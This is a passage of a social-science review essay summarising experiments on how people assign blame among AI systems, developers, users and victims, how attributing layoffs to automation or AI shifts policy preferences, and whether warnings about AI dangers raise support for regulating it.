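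It isn't clear that adding a developer helps the user in particular. Carro and Lagnado compared these results with Study 2 and concluded that adding a developer reduced the causal responsibility people gave to the user but not to the AI. In the version where the AI chose the crime, Henry's causal score was 50.9 without the developer and 38.1 with it. The AI's score went from 79.5 to 73.3, which was not a significant change. But in their own test, Henry's score did not fall significantly more than the AI's. The stories also differed in other ways. Henry's political campaign appears only in Study 2, and his grocery shopping trip, during which the AI works unsupervised, appears only in Study 4. Study 1 had no campaign, shopping or developer, and compared with that study, Henry's score was about 4 points lower with the developer and the AI's about 7 points lower. The evidence is much clearer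 that people blame a developer heavily, and more than its AI, once they learn what it did wrong.

In Study 5, the story described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the crime, participants rated the two components 69.9 and 79.3 for blame and Henry only 28.2, although he had done the same thing as in Study 1. More technical detail about how an AI caused a harm may therefore reduce blame for the person who used it. The five studies had nearly 700 participants, all from Britain or the United States. They all judged the same bank hacking, so the pattern could differ for a wrong diagnosis or a leaked document.

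### When the AI can't be at fault

Those participants could give every party as much blame as they liked. A jury in a civil case has to divide 100 percent of the fault, and it can't assign any to a machine. Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens to the share that jurors would have given the machine. Their 199 American mock jurors each judged two of four cases of accidental harm: a scam using a cloned voice, a dangerous weight-loss plan, a leaked book manuscript and a set of deleted files. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer (the company offering the AI system) and the system itself. Of the 190 who passed the comprehension checks in both cases, 36 percent gave the AI some fault at least once. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked the jurors to divide the 100 percent among the other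 three.

Three jurors in the manuscript case illustrate what could happen next. All three began with the same percentages. The letters are added here.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division, all three jurors | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Second division, juror A | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second division, juror B | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Second division, juror C | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

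Juror A moved all 15 of the AI's points to the deployer. Juror B divided each of the other three shares by 0.85, which kept their proportions and brought the total back to 100. Juror C gave the victim and the user far more than before and lowered the deployer's share.

Whether juror B shifted blame onto the victim and user depends on how much of the AI's share the deployer should bear. If a company should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee, all 15 points should have gone to the deployer, and both B and C shifted some of them away from it. By this standard, blame shifted to the victim or user in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had given the AI any fault, or 73 percent. If the AI is more like a bankrupt defendant, whose unpaid share American courts usually spread in proportion to fault, only C shifted blame. By this standard, blame shifted in 26 of 95 verdicts, or 27 percent.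 Both percentages exclude the majority of verdicts, in which jurors had never blamed the AI. Of all 389 valid verdicts, blame shifted in about 18 percent by the first standard and 7 percent by the second.

Suppose the manuscript's author lost $100,000 and each defendant pays only its own share. Under juror A's verdict, the author collects $55,000 from the deployer and $35,000 from the user. Under juror C's, the author collects $30,000 from the deployer and $45,000 from the user. If the user has no money, the author gets $30,000 under juror C's verdict instead of $55,000 under juror A's, because of where one juror put the machine's 15 points.

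The experiment had no comparison group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still included. Some jurors would probably have changed their numbers anyway, so part of the shift in blame may reflect second thoughts. The shift toward victims is still troubling, because the jurors had received no new information about what the victim did. Nguyen and colleagues propose making careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly liable, so that a victim could collect the full compensation from whichever of them can pay. This would solve the problem of users who have no money, but it would not help victims who are themselves assigned more of the blame. In 23 of the 97 verdicts, blame shifted to the victim and not to the user.

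### Humanlike machines and the people behind them

If people blame an AI because they see a mind in it, companies could escape some blame by giving their products a personality. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo tested this in early 2022, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. In one experiment, 163 people read about an AI that had put high-status people first in the queue for COVID-19 vaccines or had censored important news. Some also read that the AI was a tall 30-year-old called Tay who liked hiking, had a dog and loved Star Wars. On a seven-point scale, they blamed the AI about two-thirds of a point more than those who read no biography, but they didn't blame the company, the programmers or the government any less.

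In another experiment, 101 people divided 100 percent of the responsibility for an incident in which an AI showed violent videos to a three-year-old. When the AI was described as "Tony", a fun-loving guitarist who could make intentional decisions, its share went up (d = 0.35) and the company's went down (d = −0.34). The evidence is thin because Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and neither difference would have been significant by the usual two-tailed standard. Since the shares had to total 100 percent, a larger share for Tony also had to reduce someone else's, but it reduced the company's and not the programmer's. Participants still held the company more responsible than Tony.

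Nguyen and colleagues found almost no link between how much mind jurors saw in AI and how much fault they assigned to it, with correlations of about 0.1. But the jurors rated the AI systems they use in daily life, while Joo's participants rated the AI in the story. Someone can think that chatbots in general have no inner life and still respond to a story about Tony and his guitar.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies, with 1,153 participants in total, that measured blame separately for an AI, its developer and the organisation using it. In the first, an AI rejects a woman called Taylor for a programming job. Participants who read that it had rejected her for being a woman blamed the developer and the hiring firm much more than participants who read a different reason or none, but they didn't blame the AI significantly more. In the second study,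 a hospital's AI wrongly classes Taylor as a non-urgent patient, and after eight hours she either gets medication or dies of a heart attack. Her death increased blame for the hospital most, and for the developer and the AI only slightly.

People judged the humans by what had happened, but their judgment of the AI depended mainly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine. Those who thought so blamed the AI about as much as they blamed the developer and the user. The rest saw it as something people had programmed and mostly didn't blame it. An average blame score for "the AI" can therefore combine two groups who disagree about whether the question makes sense. The score could also change as more people come to see AI systems as agents, even if the systems do no more harm than before.

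### The person nearest the machine

People can also put too much blame on a human. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and their press coverage. Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, a human operator who had only limited control over it often takes the moral and legal blame. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, and it can happen whether or not anyone intended it.

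Elish's case studies can show that this happens but not how readily people do it. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 people. Participants considered a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with its loans, in most versions a harmful one such as discriminating against applicants. The story didn't indicate which member was at fault. Participants held the human member more responsible, by 7 to 14 points out of 100, when the other member was an AI than when it was a second human (d between 0.24 and 0.71). The effect appeared even when participants had to imagine being the human, although people usually prefer to blame someone else. It seems to have come from a belief that the AI had less freedom to act differently. The experiments were not preregistered, but four similar results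 in samples of around 300 to 600 are unlikely to be a fluke.

The anonymous conference abstract *In the loop, out of sync* reports a more direct test with 780 people. In its scenario, a hospital's AI gives a patient too low a priority, and the patient dies. Participants rated the responsibility of the AI, a nurse, the IT staff who designed the system and the hospital board that commissioned it. The nurse's rating was almost the same whether the nurse had to approve each of the AI's decisions or could only step in when necessary. Removing the nurse from the process altogether changed the rating by a very large amount (d above 1.39).

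The second experiment compared well-designed systems with systems that ignored the considerations people would think decisive and that nobody involved properly understood. Bad design increased blame for the IT staff and the board but did not reduce blame for the nurse, who presumably had a harder job with such a system. This supports Elish's claim that the nearest human absorbs blame for failures that began elsewhere, but not the claim that the people higher up escape it.

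The operator also has to have some part in events to attract blame. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's crash study, people blamed the human more than the machine, but that human was supposed to be watching the road. In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick (2024) found that participants blamed drivers and soldiers more than people who had handed the same tasks to autonomous cars and robots. As the human became less involved, participants redirected blame to other parties. This gives companies a reason to keep a person nominally in charge. A nurse who can intervene in theory, but has 40 patients and no explanation of the AI's rankings, will still attract much of the blame that would otherwise go to the hospital.

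### Scapegoat or signal

Critics of technology have long worried about the opposite excuse, in which an organisation says the algorithm made the decision, so nobody has to answer for it. Employers could blame AI for layoffs in this way. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, accept that AI systems can't be morally responsible and that blaming them can protect executives and engineers. But they think dismissing the public's reaction as scapegoating is a mistake, because what people say when they blame an AI can help investigators find out what went wrong.

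Killoran and Park distinguish three kinds of complaint. People who say they have no idea how the system works are pointing to a lack of transparency. People who say they couldn't change its decision are pointing to an organisation that gave it too much authority. People who say it should never have been allowed to do such a thing mean that someone has crossed a moral line and that a technical repair won't be enough. The scheme is sensible, but they haven't tested whether each kind of complaint leads investigators to the right failure.

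The main example is a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth. Families of dead patients allege that it used an algorithm called nH Predict to deny care that doctors had approved, knowing that 90 percent of its denials were wrong and that very few patients would appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing. It says the tool was only a guide and human reviewers made every coverage decision. Here the families are the ones naming the algorithm, so naming the AI doesn't always help the company that uses it.

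The experiments give some support to the worry that AI becomes a scapegoat. Companies lost a little blame to humanlike machines when Joo's participants had to divide 100 percent of the blame, and many of Nguyen's jurors failed to reassign the AI's share to the deployer. There was much less support when people could blame each party freely. In Joo's Tay case, the company lost no blame to the AI. Lima and colleagues found high blame for both developers and users, and Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the developer more than its AI. People seem quite willing to blame both an AI and its makers. Companies lose blame to the AI mainly when people must divide a fixed total, as they do when apportioning fault in court.

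The results are just as mixed on whether blame for an AI is a useful sign of what failed. In the two cases that Nguyen and colleagues wrote so that the deployer helped to cause the harm, 37 to 40 percent of verdicts gave the AI some fault. In the two cases where the deployer had not contributed, only 10 to 16 percent did. Killoran and Park would expect this difference. But blame for the hospital's AI stayed the same however closely the nurse supervised it, and blame for the AI that rejected Taylor hardly depended on whether it had discriminated. The amount of blame people put on an AI is therefore a poor guide to what failed. Their reasons for blaming it may be a better guide, and Killoran and Park want institutions to study those reasons.

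Participants in all these experiments rated parties from a list that researchers gave them. Readers of a news report that says only that "an AI" hacked a bank get no such list, and they may never think of the developer unless the report mentions tests the developer skipped. The experiments therefore probably overstate how much people blame companies after reading a short news item.

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect in January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office justified the law in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) by citing cases in which "AI has coaxed children into self-harm". Her office thus named AI as the cause of harm while supporting a law that stops defendants from using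 the same claim to escape liability. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and, according to a summary by the policy database AGORA, they can present evidence that other people were at fault. A company can therefore still blame the user or the victim, to whom the mock jurors often shifted the AI's share of the blame.

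## Does naming automation or AI as the cause of lost jobs change what people want from government?

When a company lays off staff, people may want the government to retrain the workers, support them while they look for other jobs, tax the company or keep out foreign goods. Their choice could depend on why the jobs disappeared, since a tariff can protect workers from cheap imports but not from automation. Economists and political scientists have tested this by describing similar layoffs to people and varying the stated cause. Most of these experiments name robots or "new technology", and only a few mention AI.

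### The same layoffs, with and without a cause

The cleanest of these tests is in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022). It surveyed 2,977 Americans in August and September 2022, in a sample that resembled the adult population in age, gender, race, income, education and region. Participants read a short news article about a food manufacturer cutting 20 percent of its workforce. In one version, a company spokesperson said only that the firm was restructuring. In the other, the spokesperson added that new technologies made production more efficient, so the firm would automate part of it with machines. Both versions warned that many employees would probably become unemployed or have to take lower-paid jobs.

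Participants then rated six policies on a five-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The table shows the change in average support, in standard deviations, when the article named automation, so the numbers can be read like d. The intervals are approximate and were calculated from the published test statistics.

| Policy | Effect of naming automation | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
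| Retraining programmes | −0.03 | −0.11 to 0.06 |
| Financial assistance for workers who lose their jobs | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.11 |
| Regulating how firms operate | 0.02 | −0.07 to 0.10 |
| Higher taxes on firms | 0.04 | −0.04 to 0.12 |
| Restricting immigration | −0.02 | −0.10 to 0.05 |
| Tariffs on foreign goods | −0.03 | −0.12 to 0.05 |

None of these effects differs significantly from zero. With nearly 1,000 people per version, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.13, so the null result is informative. All six intervals rule out even a small effect of 0.2.

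Support for retraining and financial assistance could not rise much, because about three-quarters of participants supported them even when the article gave no cause for the job losses. High support can't explain the other four results, because between a quarter and a third of people had no view either way on each of those policies, and naming automation could have persuaded some of them.

A third group read the automation article after learning that the World Bank ranks the American government among the world's most effective. They supported retraining slightly less (by 0.09) than the group that read about no cause, and the two groups had about the same views on the other five policies. Ladreit had no clear explanation for the retraining result, and with this many comparisons it could easily be due to chance.

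### What the control group adds

Earlier experiments in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection* (Di Tella and Rodrik, 2019) and *Restrict Foreigners, Not Robots* (Wu, 2022) also used news stories about a manufacturer, but their control groups read about a company with no layoffs. Any difference between a control group like that and a group that reads about robots replacing workers combines the reaction to people losing their jobs with the reaction to the robots.

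Suppose 50 percent of people support higher unemployment benefits after reading about a factory where nobody loses a job, and 62 percent support them after reading about layoffs, whether the story attributes the layoffs to robots or gives no cause. A researcher who compares the robot story with the no-layoff story will find a 12-point effect and may credit it to automation, although mentioning robots added nothing. Ladreit's comparison, between the two layoff stories, would correctly show no effect.

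Ladreit's control group read about layoffs with no stated cause. People who read such an article will often guess a cause, and some will guess automation. The more of them who do, the more alike the two groups become, and the harder it is to detect any effect. Ladreit didn't ask them what they had assumed. The two articles also differ in more than the cause. In the automation version the company gives a business reason for its decision, while in the control version it declines to give details, which may make it look evasive. If so, readers of the automation version could have been more annoyed by the automation but less annoyed by the company's manner, and the two reactions could have cancelled out. A better control article might have a spokesperson blame falling sales, just as frankly and at the same length.

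### Fairness and personal risk

Ladreit offers two explanations for the null result. People don't see automation as especially unfair, and they don't feel that it threatens them personally.

Both groups gave almost identical answers when asked how fair it was for the workers to lose their jobs. Participants also chose between two statements. One defended businesses that use robots and computers instead of people when the machines do the work better and more cheaply, and the other called for limits on how many jobs a company can automate. In the control group, 35.7 percent chose the first statement. Naming automation raised that share by 4.2 percentage points, perhaps because the company had just explained automation's benefits. About 60 percent of those who read the automation article still wanted limits, so Ladreit's conclusion that respondents "think that firms are justified in automating"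 doesn't describe most of them.

The evidence on personal risk is even weaker. People who read about automation took a slightly more negative view of how new technologies had affected American workers in general (by 0.08 standard deviations), but their view of the effect on their own jobs barely changed (0.03, not significant). Both estimates are small and uncertain, and the data can't establish that they differ. The question also covered only the impact that new technologies "have had", so someone who still has a job could truthfully report no harm so far but be afraid of what new technologies will do next year.

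Ladreit's interpretation fits a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, which found that Americans worried about automation in general but felt fairly optimistic about their own occupations. In 2019 the political scientist Baobao Zhang told people how likely they were to lose their own jobs to automation. Participants revised their views of the threat to American jobs but not their preferences on redistribution, immigration or trade. This suggests that feeling safe in their own jobs does not fully explain why people's policy preferences don't change.

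### Tariffs and immigration

In Ladreit's full sample, knowing that automation caused the layoffs hardly changed average support for tariffs or immigration limits, as the table shows. Ladreit writes in the abstract that this knowledge reduces support for nationalist policies, but that claim is based on a smaller group of people who said that an employer had once replaced them with a machine, robot or computer program.

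In the control group, these people supported immigration limits more than other participants did (by 0.42 standard deviations), and also tariffs (by 0.27). Among those who read that automation had caused the layoffs, the gaps were only 0.16 and 0.17, and neither was statistically significant. Ladreit suggests that people who have lost a job to a machine often blame foreigners or trade, but stop doing so when they learn the real cause, at least for the case they are reading about.

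If workers do misidentify the cause of their own misfortune, that could explain why people in experiments hardly react when they read that robots are taking jobs, even though Ladreit cites several studies linking the spread of industrial robots to votes for the radical right in Europe and for Donald Trump in the United States. It would also mean that truthfully telling people they lost their jobs to a machine could make them less hostile to immigrants.

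But the evidence for this is thin. On a combined measure of support for tariffs and immigration limits, the gap between people displaced by machines and everyone else fell from 0.41 to 0.20, but the estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with no change. The gap was smaller (0.05) in the group that had first read about the effectiveness of government, but that fall was also just short of statistical significance. Ladreit also looked at people who had lost a job to a cheaper worker in another country. Their extra support for immigration limits was the same whether or not the article named automation, but their extra support for tariffs was smaller when it did. The idea is worth testing in a study with enough displaced workers.

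### Robots against offshoring

People react more strongly to layoffs when they read that the jobs went abroad than when they read that technology was the cause. Di Tella and Rodrik gave Americans stories that attributed layoffs to new technology, falling demand, bad management or one of three kinds of international outsourcing. Reading about layoffs sharply increased support for government action, mostly for trade protection. In Ladreit's summary, blaming trade led to high demand for protection, while blaming automation had relatively small effects on support for either protection or payments to workers. The technology and outsourcing groups all read about job losses, so comparing them isolates the effect of the stated cause, but comparing them with the control group does not.

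*Framing Layoffs* (Brutger and Guisinger, 2021) found a similar split with real events. Almost 6,000 Americans and Canadians saw different media frames for General Motors factory closures. The frames changed support for trade policies in both countries, but not for unemployment benefits or for retraining and education. People seem to think laid-off workers need much the same help whatever the reason, and to use the reason mainly to decide whether to restrict trade.

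Offshoring differs from automation in that the competition is both human and foreign. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) separated these two differences in an American experiment that varied whether a shock was foreign or domestic and whether it came from labour or automation. They argue that economic nationalists agree about limiting imports but disagree about limiting automation, because a ban on selling labour-saving machines would protect some manufacturing jobs but hurt the American firms that make the machines. Politicians therefore divide nationalist voters when they attack robots but not when they attack offshoring.

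*The source of economic shocks matters for their political outcomes* (Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc, 2025) surveyed 3,505 Americans from December 2021 to January 2022. Each imagined that a local company was laying off 1,000 employees because it was moving production abroad, replacing them with new technology, or going bankrupt. Participants then rated, from 0 to 10, how far they agreed that political leaders should prevent such layoffs. Compared with bankruptcy, new technology raised agreement by 0.85 points and offshoring by 1.42.

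Participants also rated which leaders would be best at preventing the layoffs. Neither automation nor offshoring increased the appeal of two traits associated with populism, listening to the people and being a political outsider. Offshoring increased the appeal of authoritarian traits, such as not feeling constrained by the rules or accepting that force is sometimes necessary, but automation had no detectable effect on these ratings. The average rating of the authoritarian traits was 5.01 when the layoffs were blamed on bankruptcy, 5.06 for automation and 5.23 for offshoring. Baccini and colleagues call the offshoring result strong evidence, and it is statistically significant, but the increase is less than a quarter of a point on an eleven-point scale.

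Baccini and colleagues' participants wanted more political action when technology was the cause, unlike Ladreit's, but the two results can be reconciled. Baccini compared technology with bankruptcy, and preventing layoffs at a firm with no money may seem hopeless. The question's wording also differed between the groups. Only the technology group rated whether leaders should prevent layoffs due to "new technology replacing human workers". Some participants may have been reacting to the wording, as in the crash experiment that asked about the driver in one version and the manufacturer in the other.

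Ladreit's six policies also included nothing aimed specifically at machines, but Wu did ask about such a policy. Ladreit reports that naming automation had no average effect on Wu's participants' support for trade or immigration restrictions, though it made them more willing to restrict companies' use of new technology. People may want to restrict whatever they are told caused the job losses, without changing their other preferences. But on Ladreit's own question about limits on replacing workers, slightly fewer people wanted limits after reading about automation. Wu's control group did not read about layoffs, so part of the increase in support for restricting technology may have been a reaction to the lost jobs.

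### When the cause is AI

*Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to these designs that names generative AI. In November 2023 they surveyed 6,000 Americans and Canadians. Each participant read four short scenarios, drawn at random from a set of 81, about either AI or offshoring. The scenarios varied the effects on jobs and prices. In one, AI halved the price of smartphones and eliminated a quarter of factory jobs, but created 25 percent more jobs in data science. In another, prices stayed the same and a quarter of customer service jobs disappeared.

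The researchers could compare AI with offshoring directly because the same economic changes could follow from either. People preferred AI to offshoring, Democrats most clearly. People also cared about prices at least as much as jobs. This may partly explain why they tolerate automation, since they can picture themselves as customers more easily than as workers at the firm in the story.

Magistro and some of the same researchers reported the policy answers in a 2025 Foreign Affairs article, *The Coming AI Backlash*. Retraining was the most popular response, with average support of 4 out of 5, followed by regulation and then more social spending. Immigration restrictions averaged 3.4 and trade restrictions 3.2. Among Republicans, immigration restrictions averaged 4.0, higher than retraining. The article gives no separate averages for AI and offshoring, so these figures can't show whether naming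 AI changes what people want. They do show that many people would respond to AI layoffs with measures unrelated to AI. The article also cites Wu's finding that when Americans hear that robots threaten jobs, Republicans become more hostile to immigrants and Democrats turn against trade. Opposite reactions like these can cancel out, producing an average effect of zero.

In Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree*, Magistro also divides the participants into two groups. "Complementers" expect AI to improve workers' skills and create jobs, and tend to favour reskilling and social insurance. "Substituters" expect it to replace workers, and tend to favour immigration restrictions and taxes on firms that replace people with robots. The same announcement of AI layoffs could therefore lead two people to demand different policies, depending on what they already believed about AI.

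### Warnings about AI and work

Two other large studies gave people a general message about AI and jobs instead of varying the stated cause of particular layoffs, so they test persuasion rather than the effect of naming AI.

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024 (UC Merced, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, 2025). Three groups each read a different expert forecast (2026, 2030 or 2060) of when AI would be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. A fourth group read no forecast. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about losing work, possibly because people found it more believable than the earlier dates. None of the forecasts meaningfully changed support for retraining, a universal basic income or other government responses.

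Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, used stronger messages and found larger shifts in opinion. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, some of whom read a fictitious political statement about automation and AI. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. The optimistic one predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote the technology. A balanced one combined the two. Among people who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

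People's choice of policies followed the messages less closely. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education. Perhaps any political statement about AI reminds people that the government could do something. But the pessimistic statement led to more support for a robot tax than the optimistic one did.

Battiston and colleagues offered participants a choice of real petitions on the website Change.org. In the group that read no statement, 45 percent said they would sign one. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced that share by about 3 percentage points. The balanced statement therefore made people more likely to call for political action but less willing to sign a petition for it. Only about 3 percent of the sample actually signed on the website, and just over half of those chose the balanced petition. Studies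 that only ask whether people support a policy will not detect this difference between what people say and do.

### From factory workers to office workers

As of 2026, nobody seems to have repeated Ladreit's comparison with generative AI as the stated cause. The results about robots may not carry over. Ladreit's participants read about a food factory in the summer of 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. An office worker could read that article as a story about other people, but might react differently to news that an insurer had replaced its claims staff with a language model.

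People have also become pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. In May 2026, 68 percent of 1,000 Americans agreed that AI would cause widespread job losses within ten years, according to Verasight's *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026). When companies attribute layoffs to AI, people may now find that explanation easier to believe and more relevant to themselves, whether or not it is correct.

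Some evidence suggests that naming AI as the cause of lost jobs changes what people want from government. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Massimo Anelli and others in which workers watched a video of a language model doing the most common core task of their occupation. The video changed support for measures that restrict technology, such as an automation tax, but not for ordinary redistribution. This fits the idea that people respond to a cause by wanting to restrict it. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of workers in four countries, found that those who felt more exposed to AI at work wanted more redistribution if they valued work mainly for pay or mainly for its own sake. The differences between people who work for money and those who work for other reasons appeared in white-collar, manual and service jobs. But this is a correlation, and people who already favour redistribution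 may be quicker to see AI as a threat.

People may not need to fear AI to want more from government. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of 1,041 working-age British adults use generative AI. Those who used it felt no more at risk than the others and liked the technology better, yet they became more supportive of progressive social policy. This result would not be expected from Ladreit's explanation that people ask for little because they feel safe.

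Experiments may also be a poor guide to how people vote. In *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) doubt that people's responses to imagining they lost their jobs to AI predict what they do in real life. They point to Andrew Yang, whose campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination centered on technological unemployment and failed to win broad support. They also found that between the 2020 and 2024 elections, the Democratic vote share rose in American counties where employers advertised more AI jobs, apparently because local economies improved and more educated workers moved in. Voters in those years were responding mostly to jobs that AI had created, and they may respond differently if AI starts to eliminate jobs on a large scale.

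## Does pointing to AI as the danger raise support for regulating it?

Several of the layoff experiments suggest that people who blame a machine want restrictions on machines and little else. Most Americans already want more regulation of AI. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 adult citizens that ended on 2 April 2026, 48 percent wanted much more regulation and 27 percent wanted somewhat more. Nine percent wanted no change, 4 percent wanted less, and 11 percent weren't sure.

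A message about the dangers of AI can therefore win over at most a quarter of the public. Suppose it persuades one in ten of the people who don't yet want more regulation and loses no existing supporters. Support rises from 75 to 77.5 percent, and researchers need about 4,500 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. If support had started at 50 percent, the same message would have raised it by 5 percentage points, and about 1,600 people per group would have been enough.

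Measuring strength of support helps a little, because people who want "somewhat more" regulation can still move to "much more". If we score YouGov's answers from one to five and leave out people who were unsure, the average is 4.33 and the standard deviation is 0.91. A message that moved everyone to the top answer would have an effect size of only 0.73. Even a small effect of 0.2 would require closing more than a quarter of the gap between the current average and the top score.

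So we learn less from a null result on "more regulation" than from Ladreit's null results on tariffs and company taxes, because many participants had no firm view on those policies that a message would have to overturn.

### What an alarming article changes

Researchers have run few experiments on this question. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60 percent relied on surveys and only about one in eight on survey experiments. The experiments also measure different things. In an early one, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested how texts and pictures affected support for developing, funding and banning AI, none of which is quite the same as regulating it.

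The most useful recent experiment is about AI's effect on energy use. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans from the survey platform Prolific to five groups. Two groups read that AI's energy demands could rival those of whole countries; for example, adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Two others read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8 percent by 2050, and by much more if combined with good policy. In each pair, one text cited a scientific study and the other a news report. The fifth group read nothing.

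Participants then rated their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies from −100 to 100. The group that read nothing averaged 41.65. The negative texts raised support by 5.4 points, and the positive ones lowered it by 4.2. The increase is an effect size of about 0.1, judging from the published significance level. It was significant on the one-tailed test that Brodeur and colleagues had preregistered, but would narrowly miss significance on the usual two-tailed test (p = 0.054). The decrease was not significant on either test.

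The texts changed people's beliefs much more than their support for regulation. On a scale of the same length, the negative texts lowered ratings of AI's environmental impact by 29 points. Support for regulation moved by less than two points for every ten-point change in people's view of the harm. A ceiling effect can explain part of this if many participants' support was already at 100, but the average left plenty of room for an increase. Apparently, people can learn that a problem is worse than they thought without wanting much more regulation.

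Participants were readier to say they would change their own behaviour. After reading a negative text, they expected to use chatbots less over the next six months (by 9.3 points). They also became gloomier about AI's effect on humanity in general (by 10.5 points), although they had read only about electricity. The positive texts raised support for subsidising AI-run heating and cooling systems by 15.4 points, the largest policy effect in the study. The subsidy closely matched those texts, which were about energy use in buildings. The negative texts discussed AI in general, and the regulation question followed less directly from them. As with tariffs and offshoring, a message seems to raise support most for the policy that fits it most closely.

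The experiment didn't include a version about another technology. A fair test of the word "AI" would give some participants similar electricity figures for video streaming and ask whether streaming companies should face stricter rules. If support rose by about five points there as well, the electricity use rather than the mention of AI would explain the increase.

Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement about AI and jobs had a stronger effect. On balance, it won over nearly one in five of the people who hadn't wanted politicians to intervene. With three-quarters of the public already in favour, persuading the same share of the rest would raise support by less than five percentage points. The statement also promised to protect workers, so participants may have been responding to that promise as well as to the warning about AI.

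A warning about AI may raise support for regulation more if it persuades people that current rules are too weak than if it only makes AI more frightening. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of survey data on attitudes to AI and EU regulation, found that whether people thought existing regulation was adequate was among the best predictors of their support for legal requirements. People who were interested in AI and looked for information about it knew more about EU regulation, but this knowledge didn't translate directly into support for regulation. These are correlations, and people who want tougher laws will naturally call the current ones inadequate. An experiment could easily test the idea by comparing the effects of an article on how dangerous AI is with those of an article on how few rules apply to it.

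People who hear that "AI" is dangerous also picture different things. In a pilot survey of 250 people for the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), some participants defined AI as computation, some as a human creation, and others as a sentient, autonomous entity. After reading a one-sentence definition, 21 percent said their understanding had changed, and the two best definitions made people less likely to think of AI as conscious. The institute, which advises campaigners on how to discuss social problems, later tested messages about biased AI on 7,867 American adults. It compared people who read each message with a group that read nothing, so this study too tested persuasion rather than the effect of the word "AI".

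### When AI wrote the article

One large study changed only the mention of AI, but it named AI as the author of a text, not as the cause of any harm. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults an article, laid out like a BBC News web page, about universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone). For half the participants, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated the report. The sample is unusually good because the polling company drew it at random from postal addresses instead of relying on volunteers.

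The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in learning more about basic income by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. It had no significant effect on support for basic income (−0.02 points on a five-point scale), and the 95 percent interval of about −0.11 to 0.06 rules out all but a very slight change.

Wang and colleagues also told half the participants beforehand that generative AI can produce human-like writing and that news media had started to use it. This information reduced the label's effect on perceived accuracy by roughly two-thirds. The experiment took place in mid-2024, when about half of the people they asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. Part of the reaction to the label was probably surprise, which should have faded since.

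The study shows that mentioning AI doesn't make people distrust every related topic. The label didn't even raise concern about misinformation in online news. But the null result on basic income isn't evidence about AI regulation, because a participant who reads that an AI system has drained a pensioner's savings has learned something that bears more directly on regulating AI than on basic income.

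### Which harms make people want to act

Campaigners often want to know which AI danger to talk about, rather than whether to talk about AI at all. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (the risk that AI could wipe out humanity). The researchers work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public on AI risk.

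The study used maximum difference scaling, in which each participant saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Participants did this 15 times, seeing each message three or four times. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second, while those about weapons did modestly well. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

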